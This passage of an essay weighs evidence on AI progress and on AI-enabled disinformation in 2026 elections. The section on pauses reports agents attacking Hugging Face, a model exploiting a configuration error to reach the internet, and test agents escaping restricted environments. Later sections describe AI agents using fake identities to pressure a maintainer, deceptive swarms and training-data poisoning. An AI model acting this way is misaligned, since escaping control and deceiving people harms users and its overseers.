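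Narayanan's team measured reliability directly. A score of 70% can mean that an agent always succeeds on 70% of tasks, or that it fails unpredictably on any task 30% of the time. A company can use the first agent by giving it only the tasks it can do, but the second is of little use without supervision. Narayanan told his audience in July that over about two years of model releases, accuracy rose dramatically while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. That comparison doesn't include the models released in autumn 2026.

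Some sceptical claims have held up better than others since then. In May the journalist Derek Thompson quoted the AI researcher François Chollet as saying that AI could not do any job that existed in 2022 from end to end, "not even translator or customer support associate". Christiano's finding that AI did 40% of a set of freelance projects acceptably doesn't refute this, because a project is only part of a job.

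Narayanan's claim about creativity has held up less well and is now hard to defend, at least in mathematics. In July he said that language models seemed nowhere close to the great "Eureka moments" of human science, apart from a few possible exceptions in narrow fields. In October OpenAI published solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #189*. The average problem took three hours of computing at the level of OpenAI's Pro service.

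Other kinds of creativity are harder to test. Hassabis wants an AI that can come up with the right questions and hypotheses, not just solve a conjecture, but people had already posed the problems that OpenAI solved. Narayanan's team gives AI agents a few thousand dollars and a research question from a finished but unpublished paper, so the agents can't find the answer online. The paper's authors then judge the agents' work. An August essay listed in Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* concludes from two such cases that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. That is a small sample, and both cases came before the autumn's models.

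AI companies can partly make up for models that don't keep learning after training by replacing them often. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was one of the leading models at the start of October, and by mid-November Fable 5.2 had succeeded it. A new model can include recent general knowledge and skills, but not what a particular clerk knows about a particular insurance company. Continual learning therefore matters a lot for replacing office workers. It may matter less for AI research, because the company that trains the model also uses it and can train the next version on the company's own records. If AI becomes good enough at research without continual learning, it could help researchers develop continual learning.

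### Claims that AI cannot get there at all

LeCun thinks large language models are a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence. Hassabis disagrees. He told Kantrowitz he is sure that large models will be a key component of AGI, and his only doubt is whether they will be enough on their own. LeCun expects machines to become intelligent by another route. If he is right, progress towards human-level AI will stall until someone finds that route.

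The autumn's mathematical results can't prove him wrong, because an AI could be brilliant at proofs and never learn to handle an unfamiliar kitchen or office. But they make a long delay less likely, because a model that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis may also help researchers invent a better kind of AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. They argue that some tasks have limits that no intelligence can overcome. For example, nobody can predict the exact weather a year ahead, because tiny differences in the atmosphere grow into large ones. They suspect that many tasks have such limits and that people are already close to them. They predict, for instance, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting elections and other geopolitical events.

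Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, replied that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasts, so it would be strange if human forecasting were as good as forecasting can get. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that people owe most of their abilities to training and tools rather than biology, and that AI is another tool, so better AI also makes people more capable. Their argument holds as long as people add something to what the AI can do alone. They accept that AI is far better than people at chess, but they think few real-world mental tasks are like chess. After October, mathematics may also be a field in which AI is far ahead of people.

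### Chips, power, money and experiments

Even if current methods can produce human-level AI, companies may run short of the chips and electricity they need to build it. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* compares AI with the World Wide Web, which spread quickly in the 1990s because many people already had computers, modems and telephone lines. AI had a similar head start in 2022, because chip manufacturing was already an enormous industry and AI companies could buy a growing share of its output. Once they are buying much of that output, further growth depends on new chip factories, power stations and grid connections, which take years to build.

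Money is another limit. If the computing power used in the largest training runs keeps growing 4.5-fold a year, it will grow about 400-fold in four years. Even if the same amount of computing cost a tenth as much by then, companies would have to spend 40 times as much or train for longer. A company can increase a small training budget 40-fold, but not one that already takes up much of its revenue.

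Reinforcement learning may slow down sooner. If it uses 1% of a company's training computing power, the company can increase that share's computing power a hundredfold while only doubling the total. Reinforcement learning then makes up half the total, and another tenfold increase requires more than five times as much total computing power.

The philosopher Toby Ord, who has written a series on AI and computing power, expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027, so results from 2026 cannot test his forecast. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's recent acceleration. If so, progress could slow when growth in spending slows.

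Supporters of the fast view hope that AI researchers will make up for slower growth in computing power. But they would still have to wait for experiments: a training run that takes three weeks doesn't get any shorter because whoever ordered it thinks a hundred times faster. If w is the share of a project's time that researchers spend waiting for such runs, and AI does the rest of the work s times as fast, then:

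speed-up of the project = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

| Share of time spent waiting | Other work 10 times as fast | Other work 100 times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 times | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 40% | 2.2 times | 2.5 times | 2.5 times |
| 60% | 1.6 times | 1.7 times | 1.7 times |

If waiting takes up 40% of the project, almost all the benefit comes from the first tenfold increase in speed.

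But AI can also reduce the wait for experiments. If it makes them run three times as fast, the 2.2-fold speed-up in the table becomes 5.2-fold. Narayanan accepts that self-improvement could soon make AI much faster and more efficient, since a computer can check those gains. AI might also learn more from small experiments and cancel unpromising ones early. But methods that work in small models sometimes fail in large ones, so a company still has to try its best ideas at full scale. How much experiments slow progress therefore depends on how often small tests predict full-scale results, which only the companies know in any detail.

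AI companies can still raise money. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*. Limits on chips, power and money are a reason to expect slower growth towards 2030, but a weaker reason to expect little progress in 2027, because companies have already ordered many of the chips they will use that year.

### Pauses and calls to slow down

Companies could also slow down on purpose, as some briefly did in 2026. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks that summer, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Anthropic spent several weeks without its higher-risk training environments, simulated workplaces where models practise tasks for rewards, after pausing them. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

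This last pause lasted 11 days, about a tenth of one doubling if the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and announced it on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before resuming, the company had cut off the models' internet access and set teams of agents to try to break out of their restricted environments. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that some agents escaped and reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI then fixed.

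OpenAI also withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned release because of what Mowshowitz, in *AI #188*, calls alignment failures, meaning the model did not reliably behave as its developers intended. By 19 November Mowshowitz was writing about its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which matched Anthropic's best model on Epoch AI's index, so the public waited less than two months longer for a better Astra model. These episodes show that a company will pause over a specific danger and resume when it believes it has fixed the problem, but not that it will give up its competitive position.

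A longer slowdown would probably need an agreement, because a company that stops alone falls behind its rivals. Mowshowitz reports that the White House accord of September allowed the companies to meet and agree on safety standards. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

An agreement about pace would also need a way to measure it. In November OpenAI published figures on how the perplexity of its models had improved during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It asked other companies to do the same and proposed the figure as a measure of pace, according to Mowshowitz. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text:

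perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. If p is always 1/8, the perplexity is 8, as if the model were guessing among eight equally likely options. A lower perplexity means better predictions. One advantage of the measure is that companies already calculate something like it, but it leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and accounts for much of the recent progress. A company could keep its models' perplexity constant and still make them much better at mathematics, programming and AI research.

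## The case that people will lose the means to tell true from false

Slower progress would do little to reassure people who worry about Hinton's other claim, because the programs that already produce text, voices and video would keep working even if every company stopped training new models. The pessimists mainly argue that a familiar voice, an official document or a crowd of supporters used to be good evidence because it was hard to fake, and that AI has made them all much easier to fake.

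Ferrara (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, gives the fullest version of this case in *The Generative AI Paradox*. The paper describes four layers of deception. In the earlier example of a bank that seems to be stopping withdrawals, the fake video of its head is synthetic content. Invented customers with photographs and years of old posts are synthetic identities. When they answer a worried person's questions, the interaction is synthetic too. The last layer is institutions, such as the central bank and newspapers, which have to find out what is happening while real customers are already queuing.

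### Cheaper and more convincing fakes

A forger once had to know how to edit video, design documents or imitate a voice. Now a written request or a ready-made template is often enough, so more people can attempt fraud, and each can make many attempts. Ferrara expects them to produce thousands of versions of a message and keep the ones that work best. *The Verification Crisis* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) describes disinformation changing from a craft to an industry.

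Producing many fakes helps deceivers even if most of the fakes are poor, because checking a clip takes much more work than making one. A newsroom that can examine 20 clips a day can't keep up with 2,000, and genuine clips have to wait in the same queue.

Realistic fakes matter most when someone has to act quickly. In early 2024 an employee in Hong Kong joined what looked like a confidential video meeting with senior colleagues, then transferred large sums to several accounts. According to Ferrara, the fraudsters had faked the meeting using public recordings of the colleagues' faces and voices. The company's usual controls failed because the employee took familiar faces as proof that the instructions were real. Such a fraud can therefore work, though we can't tell from one case how often it does.

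### When appearance stops being evidence

A short calculation shows how volume and realism combine. Let g be the share of genuine items among everything a person sees, T the share of genuine items she accepts, and F the share of fakes she accepts. Then:

share of accepted items that are genuine = g × T / (g × T + (1 − g) × F)

| Genuine items among all items | Genuine items accepted | Fakes accepted | Accepted items that are genuine |
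|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 30% | 96% |
| 50% | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| 50% | 45% | 15% | 75% |

Only the volume of fakes changes between the top two rows, but the fake share of what she accepts rises from about one item in 28 to one in four. For 96% of what she accepts to be real again, she would have to accept only about 3% of the fakes she sees, down from 30%.

In the third row, the fakes have also become as convincing as the genuine items. Half of all items are genuine, and half of the items the reader accepts are genuine, so judging by appearance works no better than accepting items at random.

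The last row shows the effect of general scepticism. She accepts half as many genuine items and half as many fake ones, so a quarter of what she accepts is still fake.

The calculation assumes that she judges each item by its appearance and can't choose what she sees. If she read only outlets whose items are 99% genuine, then 99% of what she accepted would be genuine even if she couldn't spot any fakes. The pessimists therefore also have to show that people will lose the ability to find good sources.

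### How much of the web AI now writes

Nobody has measured how much of what people see is fake. Researchers have measured how much web text AI writes, but AI text can be accurate, and people can write lies too.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, an October 2026 preprint by Visokay, Pan and colleagues, is the largest study so far. They sampled 5.1 million pages in many languages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited (95% credible interval 22.9% to 24.4%). The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

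Programs that detect AI text make mistakes in both directions, so simply counting the pages they flag gives the wrong answer. The researchers ran their detectors on pages from before 2022, when the web contained hardly any AI text, and treated the flags as false alarms. They used collections of known AI text to estimate how much the detectors miss. In simplified form, the correction is:

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

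The study's main detector wrongly flagged 4.5% of the old English-only pages as AI-written, and it caught 72% of the fully AI-written texts in one standard English test. At those rates, if it flagged 25% of new pages, the true share of AI-written pages would be about 30%. The full model corrects separately for different languages and kinds of page.

The real uncertainty is probably wider than the published interval. In other languages, the main detector caught only 36% of AI texts in the available test, which left out French, Spanish and Japanese. The second detector was hardly better than guessing on real web pages, so the estimate depends mostly on the main one. Common Crawl also misses most of the large social media platforms, where much of the deception that worries pessimists would happen.

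A second study of the same archive, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026. Visokay and colleagues put the share at 33% for English-only pages a month later. Both teams used the same detector, but Bestvater's team didn't correct for its errors. It also seems to have set a stricter threshold, since it flagged only about 1% of .com pages from early 2021. A stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more AI text, perhaps especially text that AI has only edited. Until someone reconciles the two studies, the share for English pages could be anywhere from a tenth to a third.

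The share is higher among new pages. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled English-language sites from the Internet Archive and classified about 35% of those published around mid-2025 as AI-generated or AI-assisted. Bestvater and colleagues, in a study published by Pew Research Center, found signs of AI on over a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release. But they could only count pages with a publication date, and Pew notes that just 10% to 15% of pages have one.

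AI text is most common on web pages that probably have few readers. Visokay and colleagues found it on 27.5% of pages in the least connected part of the web, which includes dog-walking services and pizza restaurants, compared with 11.6% of pages on the most heavily linked sites and 5.8% on American government sites. People who get their information from prominent institutions therefore see AI text at a lower rate than the overall figure.

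There is also no good evidence that the spread of AI text has made the web less accurate. Dolezal and colleagues compared the rate of factual errors in monthly samples of the web with the amount of AI text. Months with more AI text had slightly fewer errors, but the relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance, and a modest effect could easily go undetected in about three years of monthly samples. Most of the American adults they surveyed nevertheless believed that AI was exposing them to more false information.

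### Invented crowds and invented evidence

These figures mostly cover businesses and website owners trying to save time or make money. Someone trying to deceive people can do more harm with less text by aiming it at those most likely to believe it.

Tailoring false claims to different audiences makes them harder to correct. One newspaper article can answer a claim that a million people have seen, but if a thousand groups each see a different version, written for their own fears and grievances, most of them will never see a correction of the version they read. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper on the risks in Africa, describes how an operator could also combine names, clothing, accents, religious symbols and political memories to make an invented person look like a member of a community. This scenario is plausible, but it isn't an account of an observed campaign.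 It takes experiments to show whether tailored messages are also more persuasive.

People who can't judge a claim themselves often look at how many others believe it. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI will let one operator make it look as though many people believe a claim. *Science* published the paper in 2026.

A malicious AI swarm is a set of AI-controlled accounts that keep their identities and memories, pursue a shared goal, adapt to people's reactions and work across platforms with little human supervision. Such a swarm could study who talks to whom, pick a community and join it with suitable personas. The personas could chat about football or the weather for months before introducing a political claim, then try many wordings and spread the most successful. Older networks of fake accounts often gave themselves away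 by posting the same text at the same time, but a swarm can vary both the text and the timing.

A fake crowd does damage because people learn from other people's independent judgements. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right about a question and decide independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If an operator adds 20 accounts that all support the wrong answer, the majority will be right only about half the time.

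There is little evidence so far that fake accounts have changed many minds. In 2016 a Russian organisation, the Internet Research Agency, ran Twitter accounts to influence Americans. According to Schroeder and colleagues, 1% of users saw 70% of its posts, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think this is partly because the agency relied on human labour, a limit AI would remove. But the agency's problem may have been getting attention, and automating the posts wouldn't necessarily solve that. Schroeder and colleagues expect harm mainly where platforms reward coordinated posting and do little to establish who is behind it.

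AI agents can already do this on a small scale. The UK AI Security Institute found that agents in a test had used fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer.

An operator can also invent the documents that a careful reader might look for instead of trusting the crowd. In January 2024 members of a Reddit forum demonstrated how to generate an imaginary person with a proof of identity. A false story could come with a leaked memo, a photograph of the office and a witness whose online account goes back several years. Someone who looked for a second source would find one made by the same person as the first.

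Even asking a chatbot may not help people tell whether a claim is true. Schroeder and colleagues describe the "Pravda" network, which copies pro-Kremlin articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. They infer that the articles are meant to be collected as training data for language models. If a model trained on them repeats their claims, its answer will look like independent confirmation. The design of the websites is good evidence of this intention, but it doesn't show that the plan works.

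### People who stop checking

Checking is worth the effort only if it usually gives an answer. Someone who finds that a video, a witness and a memo might all be fake may reasonably stop checking. A policy adviser, one of the experts Loth and colleagues questioned, feared this loss of effort more than belief in any particular lie.

Distrusting recordings makes sense for each person but does harm when everyone does it, which is the paradox in the title of Ferrara's paper. If nobody trusts recordings, a genuine video of a crime no longer convinces anyone, and a politician caught on tape can call the tape a fake. Courts, banks and newspapers then have to spend more to establish the same facts, an extra cost that Ferrara calls an "epistemic tax".

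Exposing a campaign might even help its operator. If readers learn that half the accounts in a discussion were fake, they may suspect the other half, and people with unpopular opinions will find it harder to prove they are human. Schroeder and colleagues expect some users to leave for private groups and others to pay attention only to celebrities, politicians and big brands. Ordinary people would then have less influence on public debate.

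But readers who retreat in this way could also return to professional journalism. Schroeder and colleagues mention this possibility and point out that platforms have a financial reason to stop users from leaving. In the calculation above, a reader who moves to a better source gains far more than one who becomes suspicious of everything. The pessimistic outcome therefore depends on people losing confidence in good sources as well as bad ones.

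### What a survey of 272 experts adds

Many specialists share these fears. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and can change their answers after reading one another's reasons.

The experts who rated "false or misleading information" gave it, on average, a 12.8% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody took new measures against it (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 18.1%). With practical, cost-effective measures, the average estimate was between 5% and 10%. A catastrophe could mean over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

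The survey defined this risk as AI systems inadvertently producing or spreading falsehoods, so the figure applies more to chatbot mistakes than to deepfakes or propaganda campaigns. Deliberate disinformation was a separate item, and so was "loss of consensus reality", which is closest to Hinton's warning. When the experts each picked the three risks that concerned them most, 22.1% included disinformation and 21.6% included loss of consensus reality. Both shares are well above the 12.5% expected from random choice, but almost four in five experts left each risk out.

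A survey like this can show what informed people fear and how they rank their fears, but Saeri and colleagues say that the percentages summarise beliefs rather than how often the feared events occur. Two experts who gave the same answer may have imagined different catastrophes, one a financial loss and the other the collapse of democracy. Reading one another's reasons can clear up misunderstandings, but it can also lead experts to agree on a mistake.

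Small surveys are even weaker evidence. Loth and colleagues surveyed 21 experts, recruited partly through LinkedIn and personal referrals, who rated the threat from fake video at 6.4 out of 7 and the threat from AI text at 6.1. With only 21 people, a gap of 0.3 means very little. The experts' reasons are more useful than their ratings. One AI researcher considered personal persuasion by text the bigger danger to democracy, because others can publicly debunk a fake video.

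### What today's systems can do and what better ones would add

Most of these mechanisms need no further progress in AI. The fraudsters in Hong Kong and the Reddit users who made fake identity papers used tools available in early 2024. Current systems can also write large numbers of variations of a message, adapt them to different groups and fill websites with supporting articles.

Unreliable AI is also more useful for deception than for most honest work. A hospital can't use a system that fails half the time, but a fraudster who sends 10,000 messages may need only one victim. This is a reason to expect harm from fakes even if AI remains unreliable for years.

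Long deceptions are harder because the small risk of a slip in each message adds up over hundreds of messages, as it does over the steps of any long task. More reliable AI would therefore help swarms that have to keep up a false identity for months much more than it would help someone sending a single fake picture.

More capable AI could also let someone mislead people through their own assistants. The Google DeepMind and Google Research paper *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) predicts that future assistants will remember conversations for years, read their users' email and calendars, and act without constant instructions. Such an assistant could be an excellent tutor, but its data would also reveal what its user fears and whom she trusts. Anyone who controlled it could use that information to mislead her without fake crowds or forged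 documents.

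## The case that the danger is overstated or that AI will help

Some people who reject the pessimists' conclusion think AI will change little, because falsehoods were already plentiful and most people pay them little attention. Others think AI will improve public knowledge by making claims easier to check. The first view doesn't imply the second. Kapoor and Narayanan, for example, don't expect AI to cause a wave of political misinformation, but they warn that chatbots often get election questions wrong and that people rely on them too much.

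### Why more fakes may not find more readers

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, made the best-known case for the first view. Hinton's warning is among the fears they reject.

They argue that demand, rather than supply, limits how much false content people read. More false content would matter only if it had been scarce or if many people had looked for it and failed to find it. But it was already cheap to make and rarely behind a paywall, and much of it went unnoticed. The average internet user read very little of it. Most of the reading was done by a small group of very active users, who stood out for their distrust of institutions or strong partisanship, not for better access. Conspiracy theories are easy to find worldwide, yet they are more popular in more corrupt countries.

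Attention is also finite, so someone who spends half an hour a day on the news won't spend an hour just because there are twice as many stories. Simon, Altay and Mercier in effect argue that g, the share of genuine items in the earlier calculation, stays high for most people however many fakes exist, because most people get their news from the same few popular outlets.

For the same reason, they doubt that more convincing fakes would do much harm. Extra realism makes no difference to people who never see the fakes, and AI can improve honest journalism too. They cite an estimate that the appeal of false content would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content before false content gained more readings than reliable content did. That range makes sense if 1% to 5% of what people read is false. At 1%, there are 99 reliable items for each false one, so the appeal of false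 items would have to grow 99 times as much to bring the same number of extra readings.

A message tailored to one person's fears still has to reach that person, and AI that writes better messages doesn't make reaching them cheaper. Simon, Altay and Mercier added in 2023 that language models knew too little about individual users to tailor messages well. That point is weaker for an assistant that can read its user's email and past conversations. They also set aside as speculative the idea that chatbots posing as people could befriend users and then mislead them. Schroeder and colleagues describe swarms of fake accounts that would do this, so this part of the pessimists' case remains unanswered.

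They acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from rich democracies with competitive media, and they credit journalists and fact-checkers with keeping falsehoods rare there. Their argument therefore depends on news outlets staying reliable. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and had tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that some legitimate outlets published them. Readers of those outlets could have come across a false story without looking for one, although most people rely on larger outlets.

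### Why it is hard to change a vote

Even people who see a false message may not act on it. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, point out that professional campaigns struggle to persuade anyone, despite spending more than $15 billion on the 2024 American elections. Kalla and Broockman combined 40 field experiments and found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. Their own nine experiments gave the same average. Other researchers removed political ads from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no effect on turnout or opinions of the candidates.

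If billions of dollars of advertising change few votes, fakes made with a chatbot probably won't change many either. But Hinton's warning was about what people know, and a false belief need not change a vote. Simon and Altay themselves report that fact-checks reliably correct false beliefs while hardly affecting how people vote. False information could likewise mislead people without changing the result of an election. The Facebook and Instagram experiment is some evidence against this, because it also found no effect on political knowledge, but it tested ordinary political ads rather than convincing fakes.

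### What happened in the elections of 2024

Nearly half the world's population had a chance to vote in 2023 and 2024. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases of AI use that Wired's AI Elections Project had collected from the 2024 elections. They judged whether anyone had meant to deceive in each case and estimated what the deceptive content would have cost to make without AI.

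They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the cases. In Venezuela, for example, journalists used AI presenters to avoid government retaliation. A Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used an AI clone of his voice to talk to voters. In each of the other 39 cases, a photo editor, video editor or voice actor could have produced something similar for a few hundred dollars at most.

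Cruder fakes, made without AI, were also much more common. The News Literacy Project, an American nonprofit, found seven times as many of these "cheap fakes" as AI fakes about the US election. In Bangladesh the ratio was over 20 to one. In India, someone cut the word "not" from a speech by the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory. Kapoor and Narayanan think crude edits work because partisans readily accept whatever fits their views, while their opponents would resist even a good fake.

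The best-known AI fake of the year was a phone call in which President Joe Biden's cloned voice told people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that a street magician made the recording in 20 minutes for $1. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an impersonator could have recorded the same message. That is true of one recording, but price matters to anyone who wants many. A thousand fakes cost $300,000 at $300 each and $1,000 at $1 each. Whoever makes them must still get them in front of people, which Kapoor and Narayanan consider the real bottleneck.

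The review covers only fakes that somebody noticed. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the database may be missing many entries, and a similar list from the German Marshall Fund has 133, but a fake that fooled everyone would appear on neither list. The falsehoods that did spread widely are better evidence. Bruce Schneier of Harvard told PolitiFact that AI did not drive two major ones, the invented stories about people eating pets and the false claims about hurricane relief. But another researcher told PolitiFact that deepfakes seemed quite effective at stirring up hostility between partisans and cementing misleading views of candidates.

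*Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers a different explanation for why so few people used AI to deceive. It found that influencers, political consultants and other creators often made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote their own side, because they feared legal trouble and damage to their reputations. If this is right, laws and social norms restrained people in 2024, and that restraint could weaken if enough people deceive voters and get away with it.

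### What changed in the midterms of 2026

The US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 provide a newer test, with better AI and far more money behind it. The Wesleyan Media Project, a nonpartisan group that tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-made ads in the 2024 cycle. IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026) reports that by 11 October 2026 the project had found 220 such ads, which cost $137 million. By the last weekend before the vote, it had found close to 300 ads, which cost over $187 million, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. This was still a small part of all political advertising. Advertisers spent about $463 million on Senate races alone in the two weeks to 11 October, going by the figures in the Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026).

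AI saves the most money on elaborate scenes. One maker of campaign ads said a scene that once cost $2 million to film now costs about $200,000, so Kapoor and Narayanan's figure of a few hundred dollars is too low for some political videos.

Some of the ads were realistic and vicious. One showed Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, laughing at a card that read "Celebrate 9/11". The campaign of Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate in Texas, released a video that showed his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, defacing a Bible with a crayon. The ad against El-Sayed carried an AI disclaimer, but Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70% of the AI ads did not.

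McFall (2026) reports in *The 5 worst campaigns of the 2026 midterms* that El-Sayed and Talarico both won and that the Democrats took both houses of Congress. More than 90% of the spending on AI ads had supported Republicans, according to KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026).

It is hard to tell from these results whether the ads worked. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and forecasters had expected a Democratic victory. An ad could have won a losing candidate some votes, but too few, or it could have lost him votes. Before the Republican primary in Texas, an AI ad supporting Paxton showed his rival, Senator John Cornyn, dancing with a Democrat, and Paxton won. Anyone who judges the ads by results would have to conclude that they worked in the primary and failed in November. To measure their effect, researchers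 would have to show them to some randomly chosen voters and not to others.

The midterms were also a weak test of convincing fakes, because many of the ads were deliberately absurd. One showed El-Sayed and three other politicians in Greek armour, plotting inside a Trojan horse. A voter in Texas told KPBS he remembered thinking "this is so clearly fake" about the AI ads he saw, but didn't remember their details. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, expects that by 2028 viewers won't be able to tell AI ads from others.

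Secret foreign campaigns had trouble finding an audience. Three groups of China-linked accounts on X drew attention mostly from within their own circles, CNA reports. A Russian operation known as Doppelgänger used more than 50 fake accounts and over 150,000 posts, boosted by over 1,000 automated accounts, but it targeted Israel and France as well as the United States. Officials and researchers found little sign that foreign efforts swayed the vote. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian pointed out to CNA that some operations may not have come to light yet.

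The older conclusion still holds in a narrower form. Producing content in bulk still doesn't bring an audience by itself, and there is no sign that AI fakes decided the election. But AI content is no longer rare in campaigns, and campaigns can buy the attention that Simon, Altay and Mercier consider the limit, since paid ads reach people who never went looking for them. Voters are then protected by the fact that ads of any kind seldom change their minds.

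Pessimists reply that evidence from weaker systems may not apply to stronger ones. The midterms are partial evidence against this, because AI had improved a great deal in two years and still had no visible effect on the outcome. The pessimists' argument is stronger for chatbots that argue with people one at a time, since evidence from ads doesn't show how well those chatbots persuade people.

Another reply is that election results are a poor measure of the harm. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, told CNA that the bigger threat is a gradual loss of trust in institutions, which election results cannot measure. He is right about the measure, because the same result could come from well-informed voters or confused ones. He supported his view with his own research on deepfakes in several countries, though the data did not come from this election.

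In a poll by a research centre at the University of California San Diego, about 61% of Americans were concerned that misleading deepfakes had affected the midterms. The poll did not measure how much damage the fakes did. Simon and Altay suspect that alarming predictions about AI could themselves reduce trust in democracy. If so, the warnings could cause part of any fall in trust after an election full of fakes.

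### How AI could make claims easier to check

Someone who saw the earlier video of the bank's head could send it to an AI assistant, which would look for statements from the bank and the central bank and link to any it found. The assistant could also trace the pictures to their source and might find that the footage of a queue outside the bank is years old. A forecasting system could estimate how likely the bank is to fail within a month.

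Forecasts have the advantage that people can check a forecaster's record without following the reasoning. A common measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − x)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave to an event, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. A forecaster who gives each of ten events an 80% chance scores 0.16 if eight of them happen. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI won't do much better than trained teams of people, an AI that matched such a team would be useful, because most people have no such team to consult.

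*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends building and testing tools like these now, so that they are widely used before AI starts to speed up technological progress dramatically. Human thinking and institutional schedules won't speed up to match, so people would have less time to understand each new development. Marchal and colleagues expect future AI systems to collect and report news, organise archives and teach, which they think could give many more people access to specialised knowledge. They say people should trust these systems only if the systems demonstrate their competence and give answers that others can test and refute.

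There is already some evidence that AI can make people's beliefs more accurate. In experiments, for example, conversations with chatbots reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Whether people can rely on AI assistants in daily life depends on how accurate the assistants are and how often people consult them.

### How well assistants do on election claims

In the final weeks of the 2024 US campaign, Google and OpenAI stopped their chatbots from answering election questions. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, later tested how popular chatbots respond to common election falsehoods, such as claims of rigged voting machines and mass voter fraud. It ran the main study from February to August 2026 and further tests in October. Ahmed reports that the chatbots consistently disputed the conspiracy theories, but most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even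 when they had made the content themselves.

Failing to detect fakes matters less if an AI assistant checks the claim itself instead of analyzing the pixels. But someone who asks a chatbot whether a recording is genuine may get a confident wrong answer, which is worse than no answer.

The success is encouraging, but it involved an easy kind of fact-checking. Journalists and courts had debunked these falsehoods many times, so the chatbots could learn the answers from existing text. The bank's customers most need help with a claim that someone invented an hour ago, which nobody has yet debunked. Discernment also requires accepting true claims, and a chatbot that dismissed every claim about elections would push back on the falsehoods just as well.

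Even an accurate assistant helps only people who use it. In the earlier example, half of the reader's feed is fake, and she accepts 90% of genuine items and 30% of fakes. Suppose an assistant would label 90% of the genuine items and only 10% of the fakes as genuine, and that she follows its verdict whenever she asks.

| How often she asks | Genuine items accepted | Fakes accepted | Accepted items that are genuine |
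|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| One item in five, at random | 90% | 26% | 78% |
| Every item | 90% | 10% | 90% |

Someone who checks only one item in five gets a fifth of the reduction in accepted fakes that checking every item would bring. She would do better by checking the most suspicious items, but the most dangerous fakes don't look suspicious.

Many people now receive AI answers without asking for them. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, cites a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation. One in five voters planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot, and about two in five had already received election details in an AI search summary, though only 1% considered AI their most credible source. If these figures are right, people's low opinion of AI as a source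 doesn't stop them from getting information from it. AI summaries could therefore help people who would never check a claim, or mislead them if the summaries are inaccurate.

### The risk of shared errors

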